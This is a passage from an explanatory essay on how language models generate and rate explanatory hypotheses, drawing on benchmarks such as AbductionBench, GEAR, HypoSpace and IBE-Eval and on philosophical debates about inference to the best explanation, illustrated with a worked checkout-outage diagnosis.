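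Madrid-García and colleagues then added "None of the above" to every list. GPT-6 Sol never chose it in the 18 cases where it was correct. GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of them, and never when a listed diagnosis was correct. A small model called Laya chose it in 9, but also in 32 of the other 52 cases, so it wasn't recognising missing diagnoses. Offering the option therefore doesn't ensure that a model will choose it when it's correct. GPT-6 Sol may sometimes notice that a diagnosis is missing, since a model that did so 10% of the time would still have about a 15% chance of scoring zero in 18 cases.

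### Choosing an explanation and producing one

Language models are better at recognising a good explanation than at producing one. *AbductionBench*, released in November 2026, measures this by testing eight models on 50 cases from each of 27 datasets. The datasets cover ten fields, including medicine, computing and everyday stories. In most of them the model sees all the evidence at once; in six it receives the evidence over several turns or has to request it.

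Two datasets, ART and e-CARE, have one version where models choose an explanation and another where they write their own. The explanations in ART connect two observations in an everyday story, while those in e-CARE explain a cause and its effect. The average score on ART was 84.5 for choosing and 38.2 for writing. On e-CARE, it was 82.8 for choosing and 47.5 for writing.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A model that chooses between options gets credit for lucky guesses, and both datasets originally offered two options, so guessing would score about 50%. If models knew the answer in some cases and guessed in the rest, a score of 84.5% would mean that they knew it in 69% of cases. For e-CARE the figure would be 66%, and the gaps would shrink from 46 and 35 points to about 31 and 18. Written explanations are also scored more strictly. Another language model compares each one with a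 single reference answer and marks it right or wrong, so a sensible alternative may be marked wrong. The researchers checked samples of these verdicts but didn't systematically measure the judging model's accuracy.

The gap still looks real, and it bears on another of Lipton's arguments, that anyone who can reliably pick the best hypothesis must also tend to have thought of the true one. For these models, being good at picking the best hypothesis doesn't guarantee being good at thinking of the true one. But they wrote only one explanation per answer, so the scores don't show how often a list of three or five would have included the reference answer.

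A chain of thought didn't reliably help. It tended to help where the model had to combine several premises or findings, and often hurt when the task was open-ended. These are some of the largest changes that *AbductionBench* reports:

| Dataset | Model | Score, direct answer | Score, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuLR | Qwen 3.5 4B | 13.3 | 68.0 |
| ProofWriter | Gemma 4 E2B | 15.3 | 52.7 |
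| MedCaseReasoning | Qwen 3.5 4B | 23.3 | 42.7 |
| UniADILR-HGc | Gemma 4 E4B | 40.0 | 2.7 |
| Matter-to-Mechanism | GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.7 | 64.7 |
| UNcommonsense | Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.7 | 18.7 |

Five of the six rows come from small models, and the small Qwen models didn't complete all their chain-of-thought runs. The larger models' scores usually changed less. On MedCaseReasoning, which asks for a diagnosis from a medical case, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 62.0 to 66.0 and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 54.4 to 60.7, while Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 42.0 to 37.5. For diagnosis from detailed findings, a chain of thought seems worth trying but unlikely to change the results greatly.

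### Measuring a whole set of hypotheses

A single reference answer is a poor test when several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids relying on one by using puzzles in which every hypothesis is a small computer program. Suppose a hidden rule turns 1, 10 and 100 into 1. The rule might reverse the digits, divide the number by itself, or always return 1. All three fit, but they differ on other inputs. For example, reversing the digits of 20 gives 2, while the other two rules give 1.

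GEAR scores a set of hypotheses on three measures:

- **Consistency** is the share of hypotheses that reproduce every observation.
- **Generalizability** is the share of new inputs for which a hypothesis makes a prediction. A program that had merely memorised the three observations would score badly.
- **Diversity** is how much the predictions differ. One version, γ, is the average number of different predictions per input. The other, β, takes each pair of hypotheses and finds the share of their combined predictions that they don't have in common, then averages over the pairs.

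For example, suppose one hypothesis predicts 1, 2 and 3 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2, and another predicts 1, 2 and 2. Together they make four different predictions for three inputs, so γ is 4/3. They share two of the four, so β is 1/2. Rewording a hypothesis doesn't change its predictions, so it adds nothing to either score. Comparing predictions is a stricter test of difference than comparing texts. It also suggests checking whether two candidate root causes ever predict different observations, because no test can tell them apart if they don't.

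He et al. collected 50,340 hypotheses from nine models, the newest from 2025. Only 17,835, or 35%, were consistent with the observations. Another 28,159 contradicted at least one observation, and 4,346 didn't follow the required format. Those rates are now out of date, but the basic failure is relevant to any abductive prompt, because a model can propose an explanation that the evidence it was given already rules out.

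The researchers also tested the consistent hypotheses on observations they had held back. In most settings, hypotheses that scored higher on generalizability and added more diversity were more likely to explain those observations. Variety helps in practice because a list of near-copies amounts to little more than one guess at the true cause.

GEAR doesn't measure how many valid hypotheses a model missed. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures this with problems small enough for a computer to list every valid answer. In one task, the model sees which parts of a system respond when someone disturbs another part, and proposes causal diagrams. In another, it sees a stack of blocks from above and proposes arrangements. In a third, it proposes logical rules for how a trait passes from parents to offspring. The researchers usually asked for as many hypotheses as there were valid ones,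 then measured validity (the share that fit the observations), uniqueness (the share that weren't repeats) and recovery (the share of all valid hypotheses that the model found).

With small sets the strongest models did very well. GPT-5 recovered 99% of the valid diagrams for systems with six parts. When the researchers increased the number of valid hypotheses, the same models missed many of them, although every answer they gave was valid:

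| Model | Validity, both tasks | Recovery of 160 causal diagrams | Recovery of 125 block arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| Grok-4 | 100% | 57.7% | 79.2% |

The rest of their answers were repeats. The inheritance task was harder, and at its highest level GPT-5's validity fell to 65% and its recovery to 48%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Few incidents have 160 plausible causes, so the small sets may be more like real diagnosis. But in a real incident nobody has the complete list, and an engineer who sees only valid hypotheses can't tell that others are missing.

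Chen and colleagues also explain mathematically why asking again may not help. Suppose a model has K favourite hypotheses, and a total probability α of giving one of them each time someone asks. After N independent attempts, the expected number of different valid hypotheses is at most

K + N(1 − α)

If each attempt has probability α of producing one of K favourite hypotheses, N attempts produce N(1 − α) others on average, some of which may be repeats. The expected number of different hypotheses is therefore at most K + N(1 − α). With 3 favourites, α at 0.95 and 20 attempts, this limit is 3 + 20 × 0.05 = 4. If 30 hypotheses fit the evidence, the engineer should expect to see no more than four of them.

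A rare hypothesis can take many attempts to appear. If the model proposes the true cause 1% of the time, eight attempts have about an 8% chance of producing it, and it takes 69 attempts to reach an even chance. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the probability stays the same for each one. They don't apply directly when a model writes a list in one reply or has its earlier answers in the prompt, because it can then avoid repeating itself.

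### How many hypotheses to ask for

For a given ranking, a longer list is at least as likely to include the true cause, so top-5 accuracy can't be lower than top-3 accuracy. A small k, the number of hypotheses requested, leaves out causes that the model might have named next. But a large fixed k leads to weakly supported filler, which Riddell and colleagues saw when they required exactly three hypotheses. Each filler hypothesis takes time to read and perhaps to test. If the ratings have to add up to 1, it also takes probability away from better hypotheses.

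He et al. use a stopping rule instead of asking for a fixed number of hypotheses. The model proposes one hypothesis at a time and sees its previous ones. It stops after three bad hypotheses, where a bad one fails to run, contradicts an observation, or repeats earlier predictions on at least 80% of inputs. A strong model can therefore propose more hypotheses, and a weak one stops before it fills the list with repeats. A diagnostic agent could similarly stop when new hypotheses no longer add a mechanism that fits the evidence. But this can't be checked as reliably as a short program, which a computer can run, so a person or another model would have to judge it.

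Asking for more hypotheses doesn't always improve coverage. When Chen and colleagues requested three times as many on the hardest inheritance problems, Claude Opus 4's recovery rose by 1.8 points, GPT-4o's fell by 1.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by about 10. Sampling more randomly didn't consistently help either.

Asking for particular kinds of hypotheses may work better. On the inheritance task, none of the seven models found any rules with more than three logical operators, even though many such rules fit the data. When the researchers asked separately for rules of each length, four models found some of these longer rules, and Grok-4 found 17%. This method raised total recovery for four models, but lowered GPT-5's by 7.7 points and DeepSeek-R1's from 25.6% to 6.4%. The researchers also used the known answers to decide how many rules of each length to request, which is impossible in a real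 diagnosis.

An engineer could prompt the agent for at least one hypothesis in which two faults act together, or one from outside the component that raised the alarm. The best number of hypotheses then depends mainly on how much time and disruption each check involves. Five or more are reasonable when a check is a quick log search, but two well-supported hypotheses and a "something else" option may be more useful when each check means taking a service offline.

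### Revising a hypothesis that fails to explain

An agent can also use a failed hypothesis to find a better one. *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents HypoAgent, which does this with knowledge graphs. These are databases of things and the relations between them, such as which drugs treat which diseases. The observations are a set of items in the graph, and a hypothesis is a logical description meant to match exactly those items. Given three basketball players, a model might propose "played for the Rockets and won the Most Valuable Player award". A search of the graph may return a different set of players, even though the description sounds plausible.

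HypoAgent works in a loop:

1. A small model, trained for this task, proposes a hypothesis.
2. The system runs it on the graph and measures how well the results match the observations. If the match is good enough, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it splits the hypothesis into parts and counts how many observations each part covers. It also searches the graph around the observations for relations that the hypothesis missed.
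4. A language model uses this diagnosis to rewrite the hypothesis and to give the small model new instructions, such as an item that the next hypothesis must include.

The loop runs for up to three rounds and keeps the best hypothesis. The score is the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that the results and the observations share, divided by the number of distinct items across both. A perfect match scores 1. The table gives the average scores on two biomedical graphs and one general graph, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as HypoAgent's language model.

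| Method | BioKG | PharmKG8k | DBpedia50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal from the small model | 0.718 | 0.633 | 0.781 |
| Best of several proposals | 0.758 | 0.704 | 0.810 |
| HypoAgent | 0.885 | 0.826 | 0.945 |

Repeated proposals helped a little, and revision helped more. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the number of repeated proposals matched HypoAgent's number of rounds, and HypoAgent can produce several candidates per round. But when Gao and colleagues removed the diagnosis and revision loop, the scores fell to 0.739, 0.644 and 0.826, close to those of a single proposal. In one case, the search around the observations found a drug that the first hypothesis had missed. How the system used the drug also mattered. Adding it to the small model's instructions raised the score from 0.231 to 1, but combining it directly with an item from the old hypothesis gave a score of only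 0.083.

An agent investigating an outage can use the third step by checking which observations each hypothesis leaves unexplained. The traffic surge in the checkout case doesn't explain why the other pages still work, so the agent could look for causes that affect only the checkout. But it would have to judge the fit from incomplete records, whereas HypoAgent can run each hypothesis and count the matches. HypoAgent also gives a full score to any description that picks out the right items, even if it differs from the one the researchers used to create the problem. That would not be enough in an outage, because the engineer needs the actual cause.

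## What does a rating of "how well it explains" measure?

When an agent gives a hypothesis 0.8 for "how well it explains the observations", the number could be any of three things:

- **A likelihood:** if this were the cause, there would be an 80% chance of these observations.
- **A posterior:** given these observations, there is an 80% chance that this is the cause.
- **A mark for overall merit:** the hypothesis scores 0.8 on a mixture of qualities, such as how much it explains (scope), how little it assumes (simplicity) and how well it agrees with established knowledge (coherence).

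Only the posterior measures how probable the cause is, given the observations. If the prompt doesn't specify which of these to rate, the model may rate one and the engineer may read it as another.

Peter Lipton called the explanation that would give the most understanding the "loveliest" and the one most likely to be true the "likeliest". On his account, as Dellsén describes it, we infer the loveliest. That works only if lovely explanations tend to be true, which is not always the case. In the checkout case, "something kept the database connections open for too long" explains little, but it is more probable than a code leak because it would also be true if the payment provider were slow.

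Bas van Fraassen's general objection is that a better explanation has to be more informative, and a more informative claim has more ways of being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this is obvious only when one hypothesis adds detail to the other. For example, "a code leak that began on Tuesday" can't be more probable than "a code leak". But the rival hypotheses "a code leak" and "a slow payment provider" don't contain each other, so van Fraassen's point doesn't show which is more probable.

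### The checkout case in numbers

The earlier table for the checkout gave the code leak (H1) and the slow payment provider (H2) the same "high" fit, and left the frequency of every fault unknown. Suppose the engineer finds notes on 20 past checkout failures. A code leak caused 1 of them, a slow provider caused 4, traffic surges (H3) caused 7, and something else (H0) caused 8. These frequencies can serve as priors.

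The engineer also estimates how often each cause would produce exactly this combination of timeouts, no free connections, and other pages still working. A leak nearly always uses up the connections, but a slow provider often just keeps customers waiting. A surge would usually slow the other pages too. The likelihood for "something else" is little more than a guess. All these numbers are invented.

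| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: code leak | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.25 |
| H2: slow payment provider | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.0800 | 0.51 |
| H3: traffic surge | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 | 0.11 |
| H0: something else | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.0200 | 0.13 |

The products add up to 0.1575, the overall probability of the observations. The code leak explains the observations best, but the slow provider is twice as probable. An agent would therefore be right to rank the leak first if it rated likelihoods, or the provider first if it rated posteriors. An engineer who read the leak's likelihood of 0.80 as the chance of a leak would overestimate that chance threefold.

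A quick check for this confusion is to add up an agent's ratings for competing causes. If the total is more than 1, the ratings aren't coherent posteriors, whatever the prompt asked for. Likelihoods can total more than 1, as they do here (1.30), because each assumes a different cause.

The engineer can rank two causes without numbers when the prior and the likelihood favour the same one. Dellsén describes an example from Samir Okasha, in which a doctor thinks an injured child has torn a ligament rather than pulled a muscle. Children of that age often tear ligaments and very rarely pull muscles, and the symptoms are exactly what a torn ligament would produce. The torn ligament is therefore more probable than the pulled muscle, although both could still be improbable. In the checkout case the prior and the likelihood favour different causes, so the engineer has to compare how strongly each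 does so. The observations favour the leak by 2 to 1 and the history favours the provider by 4 to 1, so the provider is twice as probable as the leak.

### A measure of explanatory power

Some philosophers have tried to define explanatory power itself as a number. Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, start from Peirce's idea that an explanation makes a surprising fact less surprising. For them, a hypothesis is powerful to the extent that it makes the evidence more expected. They set out seven conditions that such a measure should meet and prove that only one formula meets them all:

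power(E, H) = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

P(H | not E) is the probability of the hypothesis if the evidence had turned out differently. The result ranges from −1, when the hypothesis rules out the evidence, to 1, when the hypothesis guarantees it. The result is 0 when the hypothesis makes no difference to how surprising the evidence is.

For the code leak, P(H | E) is 0.254. If the records had shown anything else, its probability would have been 0.05 × 0.20 / 0.8425, or about 0.012. The three named causes come out as follows:

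| Hypothesis | P(H given E) | P(H given not E) | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: code leak | 0.254 | 0.012 | 0.91 |
| H2: slow payment provider | 0.508 | 0.142 | 0.56 |
| H3: traffic surge | 0.111 | 0.395 | −0.56 |

The surge has negative explanatory power because these observations are less probable in a surge (0.05) than overall (0.1575). The table omits "something else" (H0) because Schupbach and Sprenger apply their measure only to hypotheses that would explain the evidence, and H0 has no mechanism.

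The formula contains posteriors, but for a given set of observations it always ranks hypotheses in the order of their likelihoods. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of P(H | E) to P(H | not E) equals the odds of the evidence under the hypothesis divided by the overall odds of the evidence, and the overall odds are the same for every hypothesis on the list. The measure is therefore best understood as a likelihood on a different scale. A hypothesis with a power of 0.91 can have any posterior, however small.

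One of the seven conditions shows the difference clearly. It requires that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis leave its explanatory power unchanged. Suppose the office coffee machine is broken on one day in ten, for reasons unconnected with the checkout. "There is a code leak and the coffee machine is broken" has a power of 0.91, the same as the leak alone, but its probability is 0.025 instead of 0.25. Unsupported detail therefore doesn't lower a hypothesis's explanatory power, which seems a good reason to be wary when an agent's top-rated hypothesis is also its most elaborate.

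The measures also differ in how they treat irrelevant evidence. The statistician I. J. Good's older measure is the logarithm of P(E | H) / P(E). Schupbach and Sprenger object that, on this measure, Einstein's atomic theory explains the jittering of particles in a liquid exactly as well as it explains the jittering and the mating season of the American green tree frog together. On their own measure, adding the mating season lowers the score.

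This result may be right for philosophy, but it is awkward for diagnosis. Suppose the checkout logs also contain an unrelated message that appears half the time whatever the cause. Counting it as evidence lowers the leak's power from 0.91 to 0.77 and the provider's from 0.56 to 0.49. Their order and posteriors stay the same, but the scores now depend partly on how many unrelated messages the logs contain, so comparing power between incidents would be misleading.

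Schupbach (2010), in *Comparing Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, compared several candidate measures of explanatory power with people's judgements of explanations in experiments, and argued that one of them describes those judgements accurately. If models learn to write ratings from text in which people judge explanations, their ratings may resemble explanatory power more than probability. This is a guess, but it could be tested on cases like the checkout, where the two differ.

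A fact can make a failure much less surprising without causing it. For example, an automatic alert that fires whenever connections run out would make the timeouts highly expected, but no one would call the alert the root cause. Schupbach and Sprenger avoid this problem by assuming that someone has already checked that the hypothesis explains the evidence. *Causal Explanatory Power* amends their approach by building this check into the measure, so that the score is positive if and only if one event causally explains another. It also argues that the original measure doesn't properly reflect how causal explanatory power varies with background knowledge. The usefulness of an agent's likelihood estimate therefore depends on the causal explanation that comes with it.

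### Weighted scores

Many tools calculate overall merit by adding up marks for separate criteria. The Ruby Toolbox's *lex-abductive-reasoning* page describes a package for the programming language Ruby that uses this formula:

score = 0.3 × simplicity + 0.4 × explanatory power + 0.3 × prior

The page's example is a service whose response times have risen tenfold. The hypothesis is an exhausted pool of database connections, with a simplicity of 0.8 and an explanatory power of 0.9. The caller types these two values in, and the page gives no method for choosing them. (An exhausted pool is also a symptom in the checkout case, and the formula has no term for that.)

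To apply the formula to the checkout, suppose the simplicity values are 0.8 for the leak, 0.6 for the provider and 0.9 for the surge. The explanatory power values come from the table above, with the surge's negative value replaced by 0.

| Hypothesis | Simplicity | Explanatory power | Prior | Score | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: code leak | 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| H2: slow payment provider | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
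| H3: traffic surge | 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

The scores add up to 1.46, so they can't be the probabilities of three competing causes. Dividing each by 1.46 would make them add up to 1, but the order would still be wrong, with the leak first.

A more serious problem is that the formula adds its terms, so a high mark on one criterion can make up for a zero on another, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies, so any zero makes the result zero. If the engineer has ruled out a cause, so that its prior is 0, it still scores 0.70 when it is perfectly simple and would have explained everything. That is higher than all three hypotheses in the table. The formula also gives the history of past faults very little influence. Slow providers are four times as common as leaks, which multiplies their odds by four under Bayes' rule but adds only 0.045 to their score here.

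The package adds the raw prior and likelihood, which can rank hypotheses differently than their posteriors do. Adding the logarithms of the two, with equal weights, would give the same ranking as the posteriors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

Its treatment of new evidence has a similar flaw. Each piece of supporting evidence raises a hypothesis's plausibility by 0.1, each contradicting piece lowers it by 0.2, and three supporting pieces turn a "candidate" into a "supported" hypothesis. Three more timeouts in the log would be enough to make the hypothesis "supported", although they fit a slow provider equally well, and a decisive contradiction lowers plausibility no more than a weak one.

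The simplicity values are also questionable. If the leak had a simplicity of 0.5 and the provider 0.9, the provider would win by 0.55 to 0.53, so whoever assigns these values can decide the result. A slow provider could count as the simpler hypothesis because it requires no fault in the shop's own code, or as the more complex one because it involves a second company.

It is also unclear whether simplicity deserves a fixed bonus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. Dellsén argues that how far simplicity indicates truth depends on the context, and gives the example of a broken remote control. If the devices in a home have usually failed because of a single component, a single faulty component is probably the cause this time. In a large software system where most serious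 outages have needed two faults at once, the same reasoning would favour the more complex hypothesis. Both judgements rest on the history of past faults, which already belongs in the prior, so a formula with separate terms for simplicity and the prior may count that history twice.

### Should a good explanation get extra credit?

Some defenders of inference to the best explanation would give the leak a higher probability than Bayes' rule does because it explains the observations best. Van Fraassen considered such a rule in 1989 in order to attack it. In the simplest version, one calculates the posteriors as usual, adds a bonus to the best explanation and subtracts the same total from its rivals. A bonus of 0.10 would raise the leak from about 0.25 to 0.35. If the bonus were taken from the rivals in proportion to their posteriors, slightly more than 0.15 would put the leak ahead of the provider.

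Van Fraassen's objection is a dilemma. If the rule agrees with Bayes' rule, it is redundant. If it disagrees, someone who knows the rule can offer a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss, which is known as a Dutch book. The checkout numbers show how this works. Before seeing the records, an engineer who plans to use the bonus rule agrees to two bets with a bookmaker:

1. The engineer sells the bookmaker a ticket for about $25. It pays $100 if the cause is a code leak, but the engineer refunds it if the records don't show the three observations. The price is fair, because the probability of a leak given those observations is about 0.25.
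2. The engineer buys a ticket that pays $10 if the records do show the observations. Their probability is 0.1575, so the fair price is about $1.58.

If the observations appear, the engineer adds the bonus, now considers $35 a fair price for the leak ticket, and buys it back. The engineer loses $10 on that ticket whatever the cause turns out to be. The second ticket pays $10, which cancels that loss, so the overall loss is the second ticket's price, $1.58. If the observations don't appear, the engineer refunds the first ticket and the second is worthless, so the loss is again $1.58.

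The first of two main replies, from Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms, is that a loss in one respect may be worth a gain in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Igor Douven's research suggests that the gain could be speed, since some rules that reward good explanations give the true hypothesis a high probability sooner, on average, than Bayes' rule does. The second reply, from Douven, is that an updating rule can't be incoherent by itself, because whether anyone can exploit the engineer also depends on the engineer's rules for accepting bets. Douven describes a combination of rules that rewards explanation and is still coherent.

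Douven's 2022 book *The Art of Abduction* develops this defence with computer simulations in which versions of abduction can outperform Bayesian approaches. The encyclopedia also cites a study in which Douven found that people who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to make more accurate probability judgements.

Speed could matter in an outage, where every minute costs money. But a real incident is very different from a simulation in which the programmer has listed all the hypotheses and knows their likelihoods. In a real incident, the bonus might go to the best of a bad lot, and nobody knows how large it should be. Dellsén reports that most authors agree with van Fraassen that the bonus rule is untenable, with Douven as the notable exception. The majority seems to be right about an agent's ratings, because a bonus of unknown size makes a rating harder to interpret and nobody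 has shown that it makes an agent's diagnoses more accurate.

Most philosophers who want to keep both abduction and Bayes' rule take a third position, that explanatory merit is a guide to the probabilities themselves. In one version, qualities of the hypothesis alone, such as simplicity, help to set its prior, and its fit with the evidence helps to set its likelihood. Bayes' rule then combines the two, with no bonus for explanatory merit. This avoids the Dutch book but doesn't explain why better explanations should have higher priors. In another version, judging explanations is a rule of thumb for people who can't do the full calculation. Dellsén favours this approach and adds that the evidence it requires depends on the conclusion. Deciding what to investigate next requires little, while being confident that a hypothesis is true requires much more.

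On this view, a merit rating is useful only to the extent that it approximates a probability. The judgment of Okasha's doctor does this, but the checkout ratings don't, because they favor the leak for its better fit even though it is rare. The invented prompt's separate column for how common each fault is would show this conflict between fit and frequency.

### IBE-Eval: turning criteria into scores

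In 2024, researchers tried to measure explanatory merit in text automatically. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, built a system called IBE-Eval and tested it on questions that describe an event and offer two possible causes or effects. A language model first wrote an explanation for each answer as a chain of if-then steps, along with the assumptions behind them. IBE-Eval then scored each explanation on four criteria:

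- **Consistency.** GPT-3.5 translated the explanation into a program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, and a solver checked whether the conclusion followed from the premise.
- **Parsimony.** The system counted the rules in the proof, and the nouns in the explanation that didn't appear in the question or answer. Lower counts were better.
- **Coherence.** Another model rated how strongly the "if" part of each step supported the "then" part, and the system averaged the ratings.
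- **Uncertainty.** A model trained on scientific writing measured how certain the wording was, since words such as "probably" may indicate a weak explanation.

The researchers combined the scores with a linear model, fitted on a small set of examples with known answers, and chose the explanation with the higher total. The table shows how accuracy on two sets of questions changed as they added each criterion, for explanations written by GPT-3.5. Guessing would give 50%.

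| Criteria or judge | COPA | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency only | 51% | 54% |
| + number of proof steps | 67% | 66% |
| + number of new nouns | 70% | 72% |
| + coherence | 73% | 73% |
| + uncertainty | 77% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 choosing directly | 59% | 43% |
| Human judges | 95% | 90% |

The human judges were the researchers themselves. The models are now obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but each criterion's contribution is still instructive.

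Consistency was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models could build a valid argument for a wrong answer about as often as for a right one. They tended to add premises to make the wrong answers work. Explanations for wrong answers needed about 6% more steps and introduced 10% more new concepts. So an engineer learns little from whether an agent's explanation is consistent, and may learn more from counting its assumptions.

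The best single predictor was uncertainty, which isn't an explanatory virtue, because hedging doesn't make a hypothesis a worse explanation. It probably helped because the wording carried some information about which answer the model would have favoured. If so, a prompt that requires a confident tone could remove that information. Dalal and colleagues also acknowledge that IBE-Eval doesn't check facts, so an explanation can score well even if its premises are false.

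IBE-Eval's weights were fitted to cases with known answers, so they reflect how well each criterion predicted the truth on those questions. That is a clear advantage over the Ruby package, whose weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 may be just someone's opinion. But fitted weights may not carry over to other kinds of question, and choosing between two options in an everyday story is very different from diagnosing a failing database.

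Such criteria can rank hypotheses, as in the Volvo system, and could also help train models. Salimi and colleagues suggest in their survey that developers could reward a broader range of explanatory virtues, as their *CEDAR-GRPO* already does for coverage of the evidence. This might produce better diagnoses, but it might also produce models that write more appealing explanations for false hypotheses, since even the 2024 models could easily make a wrong answer look consistent. Developers would need to reward correctness as well as explanatory virtues.

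### Does a model reason abductively at all?

If models don't really weigh explanations, their ratings may measure nothing. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models only appear to reason abductively. A model learns which words tend to follow which, and people have written many explanations, so the model produces text with the form of an explanation without checking whether it is true.

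In one example from Floridi and colleagues, a car won't start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, then concludes that the battery is the most likely cause based on the user's description, even though the user has described nothing except the cold. They interpret this conclusion as a conversational habit, because people who list possible causes often finish by picking one. A model might likewise rate its own hypothesis "0.8" because numbers like that often follow confident paragraphs. Floridi and colleagues also describe "over-abduction", in which a model offers an explanation when it should ask for more information.

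They consider the objection that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. They answer that a model may have seen many similar problems, like a student who has memorised worked solutions, and that it may fail when the format changes. They cite tests in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 accepted fallacious arguments, but this evidence is weaker now because those models are long out of date. GPT-6 Sol's results on the difficult rheumatology cases are hard to dismiss as a habit of phrasing, but they don't rule out memorisation, since some of those case reports may have been in its training text.

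The argument that models don't reason because they only predict the next word is also weaker than it looks, since it describes what a model produces and not the computation that produces it. Predicting the last line of a detective story well might require working out who did it. Floridi and colleagues concede that text contains enough information about cause and effect for models to answer many causal questions. Their strongest point is that a model can't look at the database on its own, and can check its claims only when other systems supply the means. That is true of an agent with tools, but it isn't much of an objection, because a test result is just as informative whether or not the model that requested it was "really" reasoning.

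The opposing view is that an engineer should trust an agent's ratings as far as they have been right on similar incidents, and needs no theory of what goes on inside the model. A thermometer doesn't understand heat, but people trust it because its past readings have been accurate.

For a rating with no track record, the two views lead to the same advice. Floridi and colleagues would treat the model's explanation like the opinion of an anonymous forum poster, and someone who cares only about performance has no results to judge. The views differ once a record exists. Salimi and colleagues warn that high accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that a model is inferring explanations. If it succeeds by recognising familiar patterns, its ratings may be reliable for a full disk or an expired certificate but fail on a fault that nobody has written about. That is a reason to test ratings separately on common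 and unusual faults. If they held up on both, it is hard to see why doubts about "real" abduction should stop an engineer from using them.

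## Do the ratings put the true cause above the false ones?

An engineer deciding which cause to check first only needs the ratings to be in the right order. Suppose a slow payment provider caused the checkout failure. Ratings of 0.9 for the provider, 0.8 for a code leak and 0.7 for a traffic surge put the provider first, and so do ratings of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

Discrimination is how well ratings separate true hypotheses from false ones. One measure is how often the true hypothesis comes first. Another is how often a true hypothesis ranks above a false one, across all such pairs. A random order of three hypotheses would score 33% on the first measure and 50% on the second.

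Studies of discrimination set models three different tasks, and success at one may not carry over to another:

- choosing among supplied options, as in a multiple-choice exam
- judging hypotheses that another model wrote
- rating hypotheses that the model itself has just written, often with an argument for each

An abductive prompt usually asks for self-ratings, but most of the evidence comes from supplied options.

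### Short stories and long cases

In the selection tests in *AbductionBench*, models choose from supplied options. They do well when the evidence is short, as in ART's everyday stories. They do worse at picking the culprit in True Detective's mystery stories or the diagnosis in DiagnosisArena's medical cases. The table compares the best language model on each dataset with the decision model Jev.

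| Dataset | Best language model | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| ART | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| True Detective | 73.3% | 36.0% |
| DiagnosisArena | 74.7% | 50.7% |

Jev nearly keeps up on short stories but falls far behind when weighing the options against many scattered clues. An outage is more like a True Detective story than an ART one, so high scores on short items are weak evidence of skill at ranking root causes.

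Models' accuracy also fell when they could choose more than one option, by 10.6 points on average and by 28 points for the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B. Choosing several means judging each option separately, and the scoring was stricter because one extra option made the whole answer wrong.

The researchers also had a language model analyse the written reasoning of three of the models. The true hypothesis was under consideration in 36% of the steps when the final answer was right and in 16% when it was wrong. They warn that this measure partly reflects whether the answer was correct, since a model that ends with the right answer will usually have discussed it.

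Correct and incorrect traces differed less on measures that don't depend on knowing the answer. Correct traces used 72% of the observations and incorrect ones 61%. Correct traces also compared the candidates with each other somewhat more thoroughly. Whether the reasoning ran from evidence to hypothesis or the other way made almost no difference.

The earliest warning sign was a claim that the model later contradicted without acknowledging it, and incorrect traces had more of these from the first steps. In one story about a stolen book, GPT-5.6 Luna named a boy called Rusty as the thief because the thief's note was in a chapter that he knew was important. It then treated every later clue as evidence against him. In another attempt, it correctly named Uncle Ezra after considering who controlled the book's hiding place. Committing early isn't always a mistake, though. On a different story, the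 same model named the right culprit in two attempts, in the first step of one and the last step of the other.

Longer reasoning tended to be less accurate. On short inputs, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 78.5% of the time when it reasoned in two steps and 53.1% when it reasoned in eight. Harder cases probably lead to longer reasoning, so this doesn't show that cutting it short would help.

### Token probabilities or a prompted ranking

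A model's internal probabilities can be used to rank hypotheses without prompting it for a ranking. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, using 1,323 scientific papers from 12 disciplines. The options were again supplied, with 16 hypotheses for each paper, of which one was the hypothesis the paper had pursued and 15 were plausible but incorrect. Each set came with the research question and a summary of earlier research.

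Their method scores one hypothesis at a time:

1. A program joins the background, the question and one hypothesis into a single text.
2. The model reads the text. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word) a raw score, or logit, for how well that token would fit next.
3. The program takes the logits for the tokens that the hypothesis actually contains, and ignores those for the background and question.
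4. It converts them into a penalty for each token and averages the penalties. The hypothesis with the lowest average ranks first.

Rajwal and colleagues call the penalty an energy score and compare two versions. With z for a logit,

likelihood penalty = −log [exp(z of the actual token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens]

raw penalty = −(z of the actual token)

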